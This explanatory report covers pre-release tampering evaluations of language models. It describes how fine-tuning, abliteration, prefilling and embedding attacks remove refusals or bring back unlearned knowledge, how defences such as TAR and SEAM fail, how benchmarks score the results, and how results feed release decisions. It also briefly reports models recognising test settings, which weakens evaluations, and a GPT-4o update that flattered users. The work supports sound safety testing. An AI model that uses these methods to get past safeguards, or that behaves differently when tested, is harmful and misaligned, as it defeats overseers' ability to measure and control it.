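# Tampering evaluations before an AI model is released: how to run them, what access and skills they need, and how results inform release decisions

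## What a tampering evaluation is and what prompt testing misses

A tampering evaluation is a safety test in which the tester alters an AI model and then measures what the altered model can do, or which harmful requests it will comply with. The tester may alter the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, or its activations, the intermediate values it computes while processing an input. Most safety testing leaves the model unchanged. The tester tries different prompts, looking for ones that produce more harmful answers, a method usually called input-output testing. Developers want to learn from either kind of test, before release, whether the model could give someone real help with, for example, a biological weapon or an attack on a computer network. The two can produce quite different results for the same model because of how models learn to refuse requests.

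### How a model comes to refuse

Today's language models are networks of simple processing units arranged in layers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a weight as the strength of one connection between units. In pre-training, the first major stage of development, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. The weights stay fixed after training ends. When the model receives a prompt, it turns each token (a word or part of one) into a list of numbers called an embedding, and each layer uses its weights to transform these lists before passing them on. The numbers the layers produce are called activations, and they exist only while the model is processing that prompt.

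Suppose a model's pre-training text included locksmiths' manuals, and the model can competently explain how to open an ordinary door lock without the key. The developer doesn't want it to, so they train the model a little further, which is called fine-tuning, on examples in which such questions are politely refused. This kind of fine-tuning is called refusal training. The model now declines, but the training only rewarded declining and did not require the locksmithing knowledge to be removed from the weights. *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks* (Casper, 2025), a talk by a researcher at MIT, describes this as normal for language models, which take in harmful information during pre-training and, after safety training makes them behave well outwardly, keep abilities that a modification or an unforeseen attack can bring out.

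Unlearning is meant to remove the knowledge itself. The developer trains the model until it answers questions about locks no better than someone guessing, and tries to preserve its other abilities. The developer can't tell from the model's answers whether this worked, because the model will answer questions about locks wrongly whether the knowledge is gone or is still stored but no longer accessible.

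Tampering can show whether unlearning removed knowledge from a model or only hid it. If a model trained to forget how to open a lock can explain it again after brief fine-tuning on a few pages about door hinges, the knowledge must have been there all along, because those pages didn't teach it. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with biology in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They found that a very short fine-tune on harmless papers brought back much of the hazardous knowledge that most of their unlearning methods had apparently removed. According to Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, adversarial fine-tuning has consistently undone the leading safety-training and unlearning methods within dozens of steps, where a step is one adjustment of the weights.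 The best defence that outside testers have examined held for several hundred steps.

The longer the fine-tuning, the weaker the evidence that the model already had the capability and the developer's training had hidden it. A model fine-tuned on a full locksmithing course may have learned the skill from the course. The test then no longer reveals what the developer's training had hidden, but it still shows what an attacker with the same course could build.

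### What a search over prompts can establish

Suppose an evaluator tries ten thousand prompts on the lock model, scores each answer from 0 to 10 for how much it would help a burglar, and reports the highest score, which is 3. The developer needs to know the highest score that any possible prompt could produce. The reported 3 is only a lower bound on that figure, because a prompt the evaluator didn't try might score higher. Trying more prompts can raise the bound but never lower it, and the evaluator can't tell from the results how far, if at all, it is below the true maximum.

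One competent explanation of the lock is therefore enough to show that the model can give it, as *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out. Even after ten thousand refusals, the model might still give that explanation in response to the next prompt.

*Towards a Science of AI Evaluations* (Gal, 2024) gives a toy example in which a cooking assistant is asked how to get french fries out of a deep fryer and how to get a cake out of the oven. Under its ordinary instructions, both answers are safe, so its measured risk is zero. If it is told that the kitchen has no utensils, it may recommend using fingers for the fries, which raises the measured risk to one half. If it is told that there are no gloves either, both answers are dangerous. Each measurement correctly reflected the worst behaviour found so far, but Gal notes that someone could always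 add a new question and a new context, such as how to peel a potato in a kitchen with no peeler.

An evaluator can't try every possible prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, even a short prompt of twenty tokens could be any of 10^100 strings. Physicists usually put the number of particles in the observable universe at around 10^80, a comparison that Che and colleagues also make.

The prompts that testers miss matter because attackers do find them. According to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sophisticated attackers given ten attempts could still get past safeguards about half the time. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a competition in which participants found over 60,000 successful exploits against 19 AI systems already in use.

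A few thousand prompts drawn at random will show how often the lock model refuses in typical use, but not how it behaves in the worst case. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) prove in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* that all of a model's errors can fall within a small set of inputs that the evaluator never tries. For the logic circuits they study, telling a flawless circuit from one with k errors can take on the order of N/k queries, where N is the number of possible inputs.

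Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, considers a model that behaves exactly like a safe one except on rare "trigger" inputs. If a fraction ε of test prompts contains the trigger, the chance that m random prompts all miss it is (1 − ε)^m, or about e^(−εm) for small ε. Reducing that chance to η takes about ln(1/η)/ε prompts. For a trigger that appears in one prompt per million, an evaluator needs about three million prompts for a 95% chance of catching it. A trigger that is rare in testing may still be common in use. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car that was rarely tested in snow and then goes to an owner in a snowy region. Choosing each prompt based on earlier answers does not help in Srivastava's construction, because the triggers are scattered so that no answer gives a clue to where the next one lies.

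I would not lean on these proofs too hard.

The proofs show that prompting alone cannot give a general guarantee, but they do not establish how badly it does on any particular model. They concern models built to be as hard to test as possible. In real models, a jailbreak (a prompt that gets past a model's refusals) that works on one question often works on similar ones, and good testers exploit that.

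The test itself is one realistic trigger, though. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use, which could let dangerous abilities go undetected. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes a case in which the testing organisation Apollo Research saw so many remarks about being tested in the output of Anthropic's Claude 4.6 that it concluded its evaluations could not offer reliable evidence of the model's alignment.

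Wu and colleagues define their evaluator as someone who cannot retrain, modify or look inside the model. A tampering evaluation drops that restriction.

### The main kinds of tampering

The most direct method is to fine-tune the model on harmful data. The evaluator trains it on examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, or on text from the dangerous field, and then asks the original question again.

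Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a model's refusals, even when the data is unrelated to the requests the model was trained to refuse. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for comparing tampering attacks, uses this kind of fine-tuning to represent accidents in which a company adapts a model to its own business and unintentionally loosens the safeguards.

Pruning deletes the weights that seem to contribute least to the model's output. It adds no knowledge to the model, so if the model gives the lock answer again after pruning, the suppression was probably shallow.

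The last family changes embeddings or activations instead of weights. The evaluator searches for a small numerical change to the input embeddings, or to the activations at an inner layer, that makes the model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. A prompt can only produce embeddings that correspond to real tokens, but this method can also produce the values in between. A related technique, "abliteration", finds the pattern in the activations that accompanies refusal and removes it. In a pilot study, the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point found that open-weight models altered in this way had almost no guardrails.

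Attackers have other options, such as merging two models or compressing one to lower numerical precision. Casper and colleagues point out that researchers have mostly tested defences against fine-tuning and neglected the rest.

### Attackers who can change the model, and attackers who cannot

Tampering evaluations have a direct use and an indirect one, and the same result can mean different things in each.

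The most direct use of a tampering evaluation is to estimate risk when an attacker can change the model. The clearest case is an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Whoever downloads it can switch off any external filter, fine-tune away the refusals and share the result, and the developer cannot recall it. When outsiders found that an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the earlier version. Casper and colleagues observe that OpenAI cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, because it has published that model's weights.

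Attackers can also tamper with closed models, which users reach only through the developer's service. Some developers sell a fine-tuning service, and Che and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Xiangyu Qi and others in which ten training examples were enough to get OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to answer harmful requests it had refused. Thieves may also steal the weights. In all these situations, an attacker can use an altered version of the model, so testing only the original is not enough. Meta published the weights of Llama 2 and Llama 3, but Che and colleagues found no report that it had tampered with either model in its safety testing.

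The indirect use concerns a closed model, whose weights an attacker cannot access. The evaluator tampers with the weights to learn about prompts that nobody has found yet, on the assumption that fine-tuning and prompting draw on the same stored ability. If a brief fine-tune produces the lock answer, the ability is present and a clever prompt may reach it too. If determined fine-tuning fails, a prompt is unlikely to succeed. Casper argues that fine-tuning is at least as good as any other known method at drawing out a harmful ability, even one behind an unknown trigger. That would make it a way around the needle-in-a-haystack problem that Srivastava describes.

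That pattern comes from experiments and has not been proven to hold in general. Che and colleagues found support for it on variants of one small model, and they caution that prompts and tampering may not work through the same mechanisms. Tampering tests are more likely to overstate the risk from prompts than to understate it, since fine-tuning may bring out behaviour that no prompt could. For a closed model, a bad result is therefore a reason to investigate further, not proof that users can get the same answer.

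Che and colleagues justify such severe attacks with an analogy from safety engineering. Engineers design a building to bear several times its expected load, because their estimate may be wrong and the materials may be weaker than expected. By the same reasoning, evaluators should test a model with harsher attacks than it will face in use.

The analogy suits the indirect use best. For an open-weight model, fine-tuning is part of the ordinary load, so a test that includes it has not yet added any margin. An engineer can also say that a beam holds three times its working load because both loads are measured in the same unit. There is no common unit for steps of fine-tuning and hours of clever prompting, so a model that withstands fifty steps of fine-tuning has a safety margin of unknown size.

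### From research models to consequential ones

Che and colleagues experimented on variants of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already released, and left the use of tampering attacks on "consequential models pre-deployment" to future work. For a release decision, a model is consequential if releasing it could materially change the risk of severe harm. An example is a model that could guide a novice through the difficult parts of making a pathogen. The lock model would not qualify, because the same information is already available in library manuals.

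According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, several developers report that their evaluations no longer rule out a "high" risk of biological misuse, and others are close to releasing similarly capable models with open weights. Yet in their 2026 survey of the field, Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it with adversarial fine-tuning before release.

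Che and colleagues also wrote that it was "not yet clear" how best to turn an evaluation's outcome into a recommendation. If forty steps of fine-tuning restore a dangerous answer, the developer cannot tell from that number whether to release the model, restrict it or hold it back. The Singapore document, published more than a year later, still lists how to use audit results in risk decisions as a subject for further research.

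## Setting up the test: the attacker, the budget and the model version

Before altering the model's weights, the evaluator has to decide what kind of attacker to imitate, how large that attacker's budget is, what the tampering should elicit, and which saved version of the model to use. Most of these choices depend on how the developer plans to release the model, so a test plan starts with the release plan.

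### The release route

A tampering test directly imitates an attacker if the developer will publish the weights, but it gives only indirect evidence about attacks if the model stays behind the developer's own service. A developer who confuses these cases may hold back a closed model because tampering produced an answer that no user could obtain, or may publish an open model because it refuses harmful requests, even though anyone can remove those refusals.

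A fine-tuning service lies between these routes. The customer uploads training data, and the provider trains the model and hosts the altered copy. Thinking Machines sells such a service, Tinker. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) argues that this kind of service carries less risk than open weights because the provider can monitor use, maintain guardrails and revoke access.

An evaluator therefore has to test those controls along with the model. In *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning with auditing agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) warn that an attack may escape detection when the training data is only implicitly harmful. They built an automated auditor that inspects the data before the fine-tuned model is deployed, and showed that it can catch harmful fine-tuning. An evaluator who skips the provider's screening and trains the weights directly will overstate the risk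 from the service, while uploading only blatantly harmful examples will understate it, because the screening will probably block them.

Casper and colleagues make an exception for a service that is a step towards open weights. The developer wants to see realistic misuse, so it has little reason to restrict the data users train on, which leaves attackers little reason to disguise theirs. But an attacker who knows that the weights will be released could wait for them, so seeing little misuse during the trial period is weak evidence that there will be little after release.

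Many models are released in more than one way. According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by British and American government institutes, Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish its weights by July 27, which left outsiders eleven days to test it first. Z.AI, another Chinese developer, gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. The test for open weights is the right one for both models, even though each began as a hosted service.

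### The attacker and the budget

Z.AI and the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI sort attackers into four tiers. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, describe them as follows:

- Ordinary users leave the weights alone and rely on published jailbreaks and other ready-made tools.
- Skilled developers have a single computing node and publicly available software for fine-tuning and editing models.
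- Professional teams can fine-tune the whole model and build agents and other systems around it.
- Well-resourced actors have expertise, private data, money and computing power comparable to those of the developer.

For refusal removal, the evaluator should imitate the most capable attacker who might plausibly share the result, and assume that everyone else will have it too. Tse and colleagues explain that a professional team can strip the safeguards once and post the modified model, which ordinary users can then download and run without any skill at tampering. Testing each tier separately and finding that only a professional team could remove the refusals would therefore offer little reassurance.

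An attacker who has a model's weights also needs the hardware to run them. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) lists at least two terabytes of graphics memory for the full-precision version of Inkling, the company's 975-billion-parameter open model, and at least 600 gigabytes for a compressed one. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, by contrast, runs on a single 80-gigabyte processor. Tse and colleagues accept that these hardware demands concentrate misuse risk from the largest models among well-resourced actors. But the barrier is weaker if attackers can use a model that someone else hosts. Outside companies already serve Inkling to customers, and a careless or hostile one could just as easily serve a copy of a model with its safeguards removed.

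A test plan should state the attacker's budget in several units. Researchers often count fine-tuning steps, but Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They also think it is unclear whether the difficulty of obtaining training data hinders attackers much. When the testing organisation METR reviewed OpenAI's plans for tampering with gpt-oss, it asked the company to state its assumptions about computing power, expertise and access to data (METR, 2025). The plan should also state how many attempts the attacker gets.

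If the budget is too small, the developer may conclude that safeguards hold when a better-funded attacker could remove them. The budget also needs an upper limit, because enough training on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and an attacker with enough money could build a model from scratch and ignore the release. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's account of the gpt-oss tests, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) set the budget just below that level, assuming an attacker who could spend millions of dollars on further training but could not produce a comparable model alone.

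METR notes that OpenAI's definition excluded a biology start-up that heavily retrains a model for its own purposes and then publishes the weights. Such a company intends no harm, but it may have better data than any attacker.

### Removing refusals and adding ability

Suppose the lock model from the previous section answers 4 of 100 hard locksmithing questions correctly as released, because it refuses almost all of them. The score rises to 40 after the evaluator removes the refusals, and to 70 after the evaluator also trains the model on a locksmithing course.

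Anyone with a stripped copy gets the first 36 points of that rise, because the ability was already in the weights. The other 30 came from the course. An attacker needs the course to gain those points, and could perhaps have gotten the same result by training some other open model on it. If the evaluator reports only that tampering raised the score from 4 to 70, the developer can't tell how much of the danger comes from releasing this particular model.

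The evaluator should make two tampered versions of the model, one with refusals removed and one that is also trained in the dangerous field. The evaluator then tests both on the same questions and reports their scores next to the untouched model's. Wallace and colleagues did this for gpt-oss. The untouched model scored zero on one set of biology questions because it refused to answer, so the score didn't measure its knowledge. METR had asked OpenAI to show which failures were refusals and which came from a lack of ability.

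If an evaluator runs only one version, the error depends on which one is left out. Thinking Machines fine-tuned variants of Inkling to comply with harmful requests and found that they gave no new help with weapons or cyberattacks. It calls this a study of worst-case capabilities, but it describes variants optimised for compliance and mentions no extra training in biology or hacking. The result is good evidence about the capabilities Inkling already had, but weaker evidence about what a professional team could add with a good dataset.

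A model that hardly refuses poses the opposite problem. Kimi K3 helped the two government institutes with exploit development and offensive cyber operations "without pushback", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* (2026). Removing refusals from such a model would reveal little about its hacking ability. An evaluator would learn more by training the model in hacking, because one who only removed refusals might mistake the unchanged score for the limit of the model's ability.

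Careless refusal removal can damage the model, which makes the split less reliable because the second score then understates the model's knowledge. Hossain and colleagues guard against this by counting only attacks that leave the model useful.

### More than one kind of attack

TAR and SEAM, two defences against harmful fine-tuning, both assume that the attacker will do some training. TAR simulates such attacks during the model's own training and rewards the model for still refusing afterwards. SEAM links harmful and harmless learning, so that training the model to be harmful also makes it worse at everything else.

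In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tried two attacks that need no fine-tuning, abliteration and prefilling. Abliteration removes a model's refusal pattern. In prefilling, the attacker starts the model's reply with words that agree to help, and the model continues from there. They ran both attacks on versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used another model to judge whether the answers were harmful.

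On one benchmark, abliteration raised the share of harmful answers from 2% to 73% for the model with SEAM, from 5% to 26% for the model with TAR, and from 13% to 85% for the model with neither defence. TAR evidently blocks part of the attack, while SEAM blocks very little. Prefilling did much less on its own, but it could strengthen abliteration. On a smaller SEAM model, the share of harmful answers reached 41% with abliteration alone, 20% with prefilling alone, and 80% with both.

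These figures favour the attacker, because Kuo and colleagues tried up to 96 settings of abliteration and counted a request as a success if any one of them produced a harmful answer. Ten settings, chosen in a trial on separate prompts, recovered 85% of the full effect on average. With a single setting picked at random, the SEAM model gave harmful answers to only 4% of requests, compared with 58% for the best single setting found in the trial. An evaluator who ran the attack once with an arbitrary setting could easily have reported that the defence was robust.

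*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, extends the finding to other kinds of safeguard. It tested three models, including one that had learned safe behaviour during pre-training and one with a self-destructive defence. One attack combined malicious system instructions with prefilling, and the other removed the refusal pattern. Harmful responses rose substantially under both, and the paper recommends testing prompts, internal representations and weights before release. The models in these two papers have at most nine billion parameters, so the percentages may not apply to a frontier model. Frontier models can probably fail for the same reason, though, because a defence that only stops one method of breaking refusals leaves the knowledge where another method can reach it.

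Distillation (training another model on this one's outputs) and inserting hidden triggers add to the kinds of tampering already described, and each kind has many settings. Casper and colleagues write that testing exhaustively would take too much compute and that nobody yet knows which configurations are redundant. A workable compromise is to run at least one attack at each of the three levels, starting with the cheapest, and then use the remaining budget to tune and combine the attacks that work. CTC at West Point's *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) includes abliteration among the things to test before an open release.

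Evaluators should also run each attack on a model with no special defence, as in the experiment by Kuo and colleagues. If the attack fails there too, the evaluator has probably made a mistake, and the attack's failure on the candidate model is not evidence that the candidate resists tampering.

The altered model also needs the tools that an attacker would connect to it. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model with almost no knowledge of biological threats still answered questions about them when given a relevant text. Testing that model from memory alone, without documents or a web browser, would have underestimated what a user could do with it.

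### The version of the model

Developers often keep training a model until shortly before release, but a serious tampering evaluation takes time. The evaluator can wait for the final weights and risk having too little time, or start on an earlier checkpoint that may differ from the released model. Wallace and colleagues used a near-final checkpoint of gpt-oss. They describe its capabilities as similar to those of the released model, but warn that their numbers are not exactly comparable with those in the model card, which come from the release version.

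Starting early is usually better, provided that the evaluator checks the final weights afterwards. Similar scores on general benchmarks are not enough, because a last round of refusal training might leave a model's science scores unchanged but still alter how easily an attacker can remove its refusals. The evaluator should at least repeat the dangerous-capability questions and the most successful low-budget attack on the version that the developer will publish.

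There may be more than one such version. Thinking Machines, for example, distributes Inkling at full precision and in a compressed format. Compression alone is known to impair safety, and more attackers can afford to run the compressed copy, so it is worth testing too.

Some later changes call for more than a quick check. Tse and colleagues recommend writing down "delta evaluation" triggers, which are changes after which the developer must retest the affected parts and may not rely on the old results. Their triggers are material changes to the training data, the post-training methods, the architecture, the model's use of tools and ability to act as an agent, or the release mode. A change in release mode matters even if the weights stay the same, because testing a model as a closed service doesn't assess the risks of publishing it.

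### Comparison models and the deciding result

A score of 70 on the lock questions means little on its own. If a downloadable model already scores 72, releasing the new model gives a burglar little they couldn't already get. The risk that a release adds to what is already available is called marginal risk, and it depends heavily on which models the evaluator compares and how.

Tampering with every comparison model as thoroughly as the model being tested takes a lot of resources. Wallace and colleagues tampered with gpt-oss but not with the open models they compared it with, and they acknowledge that this understates what those models could do. The understatement made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. Their closed comparison model, a version of OpenAI's o3 without refusals, may have had the opposite effect. They used it as an upper bound on what an attacker could get from o3 by jailbreaking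 or by splitting a harmful request into innocent parts. Real attackers presumably get less, so a model that scores below this version of o3 could still offer them something new. An evaluator without the resources to treat every comparison model equally can at least remove the refusals from all of them, and train only the strongest in the field being tested.

The list of comparison models also goes out of date quickly. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI began by comparing gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, then added two stronger open models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, when they came out partway through. The outside testers at SecureBio had found the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally ahead of DeepSeek's model, but after comparing it with the newer models, OpenAI concluded that it did not significantly advance the state of the art.

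Adding these models was reasonable, since attackers could already download them. But a developer who can add comparisons after an unwelcome result has an incentive to keep looking until one helps. The plan should set the rule for inclusion in advance, for instance by counting every open model published by a certain date. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says that for its comparisons of cyber capabilities, it chose models that were candidates to lead the open-weight field when they were released. It found that leading open models were four to seven months behind closed ones, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025 (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*). A list of comparison models drawn up half a year before release could therefore be badly out of date.

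The developer should also write down, before the test, which result would change its decision. Otherwise it is too easy to decide afterwards that whatever score the model got is acceptable. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or the procedure for registering them. Outsiders therefore can't check whether any result could have stopped the release. Ideally, METR would like developers to publish thresholds and keep them the same across models. Because new benchmarks make that difficult, it suggests updating the thresholds regularly and showing each update to the public or outside reviewers before any evaluation uses it.

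### A sample test plan

The plan below is an illustration with an invented model, budget and thresholds. A real developer would have to justify each number.

| Choice | Plan for "Tarn", an invented model with 200 billion parameters |
|---|---|
| Release route | Hosted service in March, open weights in May. The team tests for open weights. |
| Question | Would publishing Tarn give a novice more help with dangerous biology than existing open models do? |
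| Attacker | A professional team that strips the safeguards and posts the result for anyone to use. It cannot train a comparable model from scratch. |
| Budget | $200,000 of computing, six weeks, two engineers and one biologist. Public data plus a small expert-written set. Up to 40 settings per attack. |
| Version A | Tarn as released. |
| Version B | Tarn with refusals removed. |
| Version C | Tarn with refusals removed and further training in biology. |
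| Attacks | For B, at least one attack each on prompts, activations and weights, then the best two combined. For C, two different fine-tuning methods. |
| Control | The team runs every refusal-removal attack on an older open model that is known to give way. |
| Tools | All versions get a web browser, with sites that contain the answers blocked. |
| Checkpoint | Work starts on the April release candidate. The team repeats A and the strongest attack from B on the final weights and on the compressed copy. |
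| Retest triggers | New training data, a new round of post-training, a change of architecture, new tools or agent abilities, or an earlier or wider release. |
| Comparison models | The three strongest open models in biology two weeks before release. The team removes refusals from all three and gives the strongest the same training as C. |
| Result that stops publication | B or C beats its best counterpart by more than five points on two of three question sets, or matches human experts on all three, whatever the other models score. Tarn then stays a hosted service. |
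| Result that counts as a failed test | The control attacks do not work, or C scores below B. The team repairs the method and runs it again. |
| Record | An outside reviewer receives a dated copy before the first run. The team logs every later change with its reason. |

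## Scoring the result, and how a model can look safer than it is

After tampering with a model, an evaluator has to reduce thousands of answers to a few figures that a developer can act on, and the choice of figures matters a great deal. Several research groups have reported that their defences withstood thousands of steps of fine-tuning, but other researchers then broke those defences by changing little more than the order of the training data.

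### The TamperBench procedure

Research groups have mostly scored tampering with their own attacks and their own tests, which makes their defences hard to compare. Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to give them a common procedure. They applied it to 21 open-weight models of up to eight billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Five of these were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to which other researchers had added a defence. For each model, the evaluator does the following:

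1. Score the untouched model for harmfulness and for general ability. The harmfulness test, StrongREJECT, is a set of harmful requests. A second model judges whether each answer refuses and, if not, how specific and convincing it is, which gives a score from 0 to 1. The ability test is 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in 14 subjects with ten options per question.
2. Pick one of nine attacks. Six fine-tune the model on harmful examples, two fine-tune it on harmless ones, and one alters its embeddings.
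3. Run the attack 40 times with different settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. A search program picks new settings based on the earlier results.
4. Discard every run in which the model lost more than 10% of its original MMLU-Pro score. A model that started at 50% must still score at least 45%.
5. Record the highest harmfulness score among the remaining runs, then repeat with the next attack.

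The highest score across all nine attacks is the model's worst-case score. For 21 models, the procedure adds up to 7,560 runs.

### Why the ability loss needs a cap

A damaged model can comply with every request without giving any useful help. Suppose an evaluator fine-tunes the lock model so heavily that it answers every question with detailed nonsense. A count of refusals would suggest that the safeguards are gone, but the model's instructions would not help a burglar open a door. The StrongREJECT judge only partly corrects for this, because nonsense can be both specific and convincing.

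Hossain and colleagues also ran the search without the cap, looking only for the highest harmfulness score. Full fine-tuning then lowered Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing. Reporting only the harmfulness score would have overstated the danger of that model.

The 10% limit is a convention. When Hossain and colleagues relaxed it to 20%, harmfulness rose further, most noticeably for two of the smaller Qwen models. Attackers may also need only some of a model's abilities. Someone who wants help with a pathogen can still get it from a model that has become worse at law and history. MMLU-Pro was a fair stand-in for several other abilities. When its score fell by at least 10%, scores on tests of instruction-following, conversation, mathematics and coding each fell by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of cases. Those tests don't cover biology, so an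 evaluator worried about biological weapons should also limit the drop in score on ordinary biology questions.

Weak ability can also make a model look safer than it is. After malicious tampering, the small Qwen3-0.6B-Base had an average harmfulness score of 0.76, compared with 0.84 for the larger Qwen3-8B-Base. The small model refused about as rarely as the large one, but its harmful answers were vaguer and less convincing.

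A defence can also make a model look safer than it is by damaging the model before any attack. The cap doesn't account for this damage, because it measures losses from the defended model's own starting score. The published version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with TAR, the defence that simulates fine-tuning attacks during training, had a worst-case score 0.12 below that of the undefended model. Some of that protection was real, since the defended model still refused 38% of requests after malicious tampering, compared with 10% for the undefended model. But before any attack, it scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro, while the undefended model scored about 45%. It left out the answer letter the exam asked for in 22% of its answers, but even when a judge model gave credit for correct answers without a letter, its score rose only to 24%.

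### What TamperBench found

All 21 models had worst-case scores above 0.74. The undefended models with seven or eight billion parameters scored between 0.86 and 0.90.

The most severe attack was usually a form of jailbreak-tuning, in which the attacker fine-tunes the model on harmful examples that already contain a jailbreak. It produced the highest score for 14 of the 21 models and averaged 0.84. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmful data was close behind, at 0.82 when it changed all the weights and 0.81 with LoRA, a cheaper method that trains a small set of added weights. An evaluator who can't run all nine attacks therefore loses little, on average, by starting with ordinary fine-tuning. The embedding attack had comparatively little effect on the larger models in the set.

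Larger models were no harder to tamper with. Hossain and colleagues ran 30 trials of harmful LoRA fine-tuning on two larger models, using only 64 training examples. Qwen3-32B reached 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3-8B, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8B version. Jailbreak-tuning took Qwen3-32B to 0.88, almost the same as the 0.89 for Qwen3-8B. These results are some evidence that size alone doesn't protect a model, but they are preliminary and include no defended models, and the largest open-weight models are many times bigger than those tested.

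The defences mostly failed. Besides the five published versions, Hossain and colleagues applied seven defences to each of three models and attacked the resulting models. Four of the defences left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended score on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Two others, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from around 40% to below 10%, yet the models still averaged at least 0.70 for harmfulness. TAR lowered the average for Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.85 to 0.79 and had no effect on the other two models.

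A weaker attack would have made the defences look much more effective. Some of them were designed for a milder threat, so Hossain and colleagues also tried an attack of at most 64 steps in which only 2% of the training data was harmful. With carefully tuned settings, a defence called Booster cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score under this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full-strength attack, the harmfulness score was at least 0.82 for every version of the defences in that experiment. Booster may well help a company that fine-tunes a model on data with a few harmful examples in it, but it would not stop anyone who set out to remove the model's refusals.

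The scores also depend on the judge. When Hossain and colleagues graded the same answers with a second judge, a small model trained for the task, the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average score under malicious attacks fell from 0.85 to 0.76. A developer who compares a new model's score with a published one therefore needs to use the judge that produced the published score.

If every model fails a test, developers can't use it to choose which one to release, but the result still undermines any argument for release that relies on the model continuing to refuse harmful requests once its weights are public.

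### Measuring along the way

TamperBench scores a model after each attack has finished. Suppose two versions of the lock model are fine-tuned for 500 steps. One starts explaining the lock at step 50 and the other at step 400, and both still explain it at the end. They get the same final score, although the second took eight times as many steps to break.

*TamperTest* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) instead tested 11 models every 100 steps during 500-step attacks. Each test measured safety, S, as the share of questions the model got wrong on WMDP-Bio, a four-option multiple-choice test of weapons-related biology, and capability, C, as its average accuracy on three general tests. The overall score, called the tamper resistance integral, is the area under the curve of S × C over the attack. Because S is multiplied by C, a model can't earn a high score by becoming useless.

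Suppose both lock models keep a capability of 0.6 throughout, and their safety drops from 0.75 to 0.35 when they fail. At the end of the attack, the product is 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.21 for both. But averaged over the whole attack, it is 0.23 for the model that failed at step 50 and 0.40 for the one that failed at step 400.

In Dahlgren and Muhamed's ranking, the TAR model came last, at 0.145. Its average safety was high, at 0.917, but its average capability was 0.144. A safety of 0.917 means it got only about 8% of the biology questions right, when guessing would get 25%. The model probably wasn't giving usable answers. This kind of breakdown makes a model look safer on a knowledge test but more dangerous on a test that counts refusals.

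The integral also has weaknesses. A model that starts out good at general questions and poor at hazardous biology will score well even if its safeguards do nothing. The top score, 0.358, went to Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini, which has no special defence against tampering. Small differences in score also mean little. Dahlgren and Muhamed report that latent adversarial training, a defence that disturbs a model's activations during training, beat the undefended baseline by 0.321 to 0.316. But in their tests, changing only the batch size (the number of examples per step) moved the baseline's score by 0.022, more than four times that gap. The baseline was also a slightly newer model, Llama 3.1 instead of Llama 3.

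Publishing the whole curve along with the integral is better than publishing the integral alone. Dahlgren and Muhamed found that models sometimes recovered temporarily partway through an attack, so a single reading can be misleading. Readings every 100 steps are also too coarse for weak safeguards, because a model that fails at step 10 looks the same as one that fails at step 90.

### How robustness claims fell apart

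*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR and described it as the first method to prove robust under the paper's red-teaming, which consisted of 28 attacks, mostly variations on fine-tuning. The claim covered up to 5,000 steps. RepNoise, another defence from 2024, tries to turn the model's internal representation of harmful text into random noise. Its developers reported that the model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

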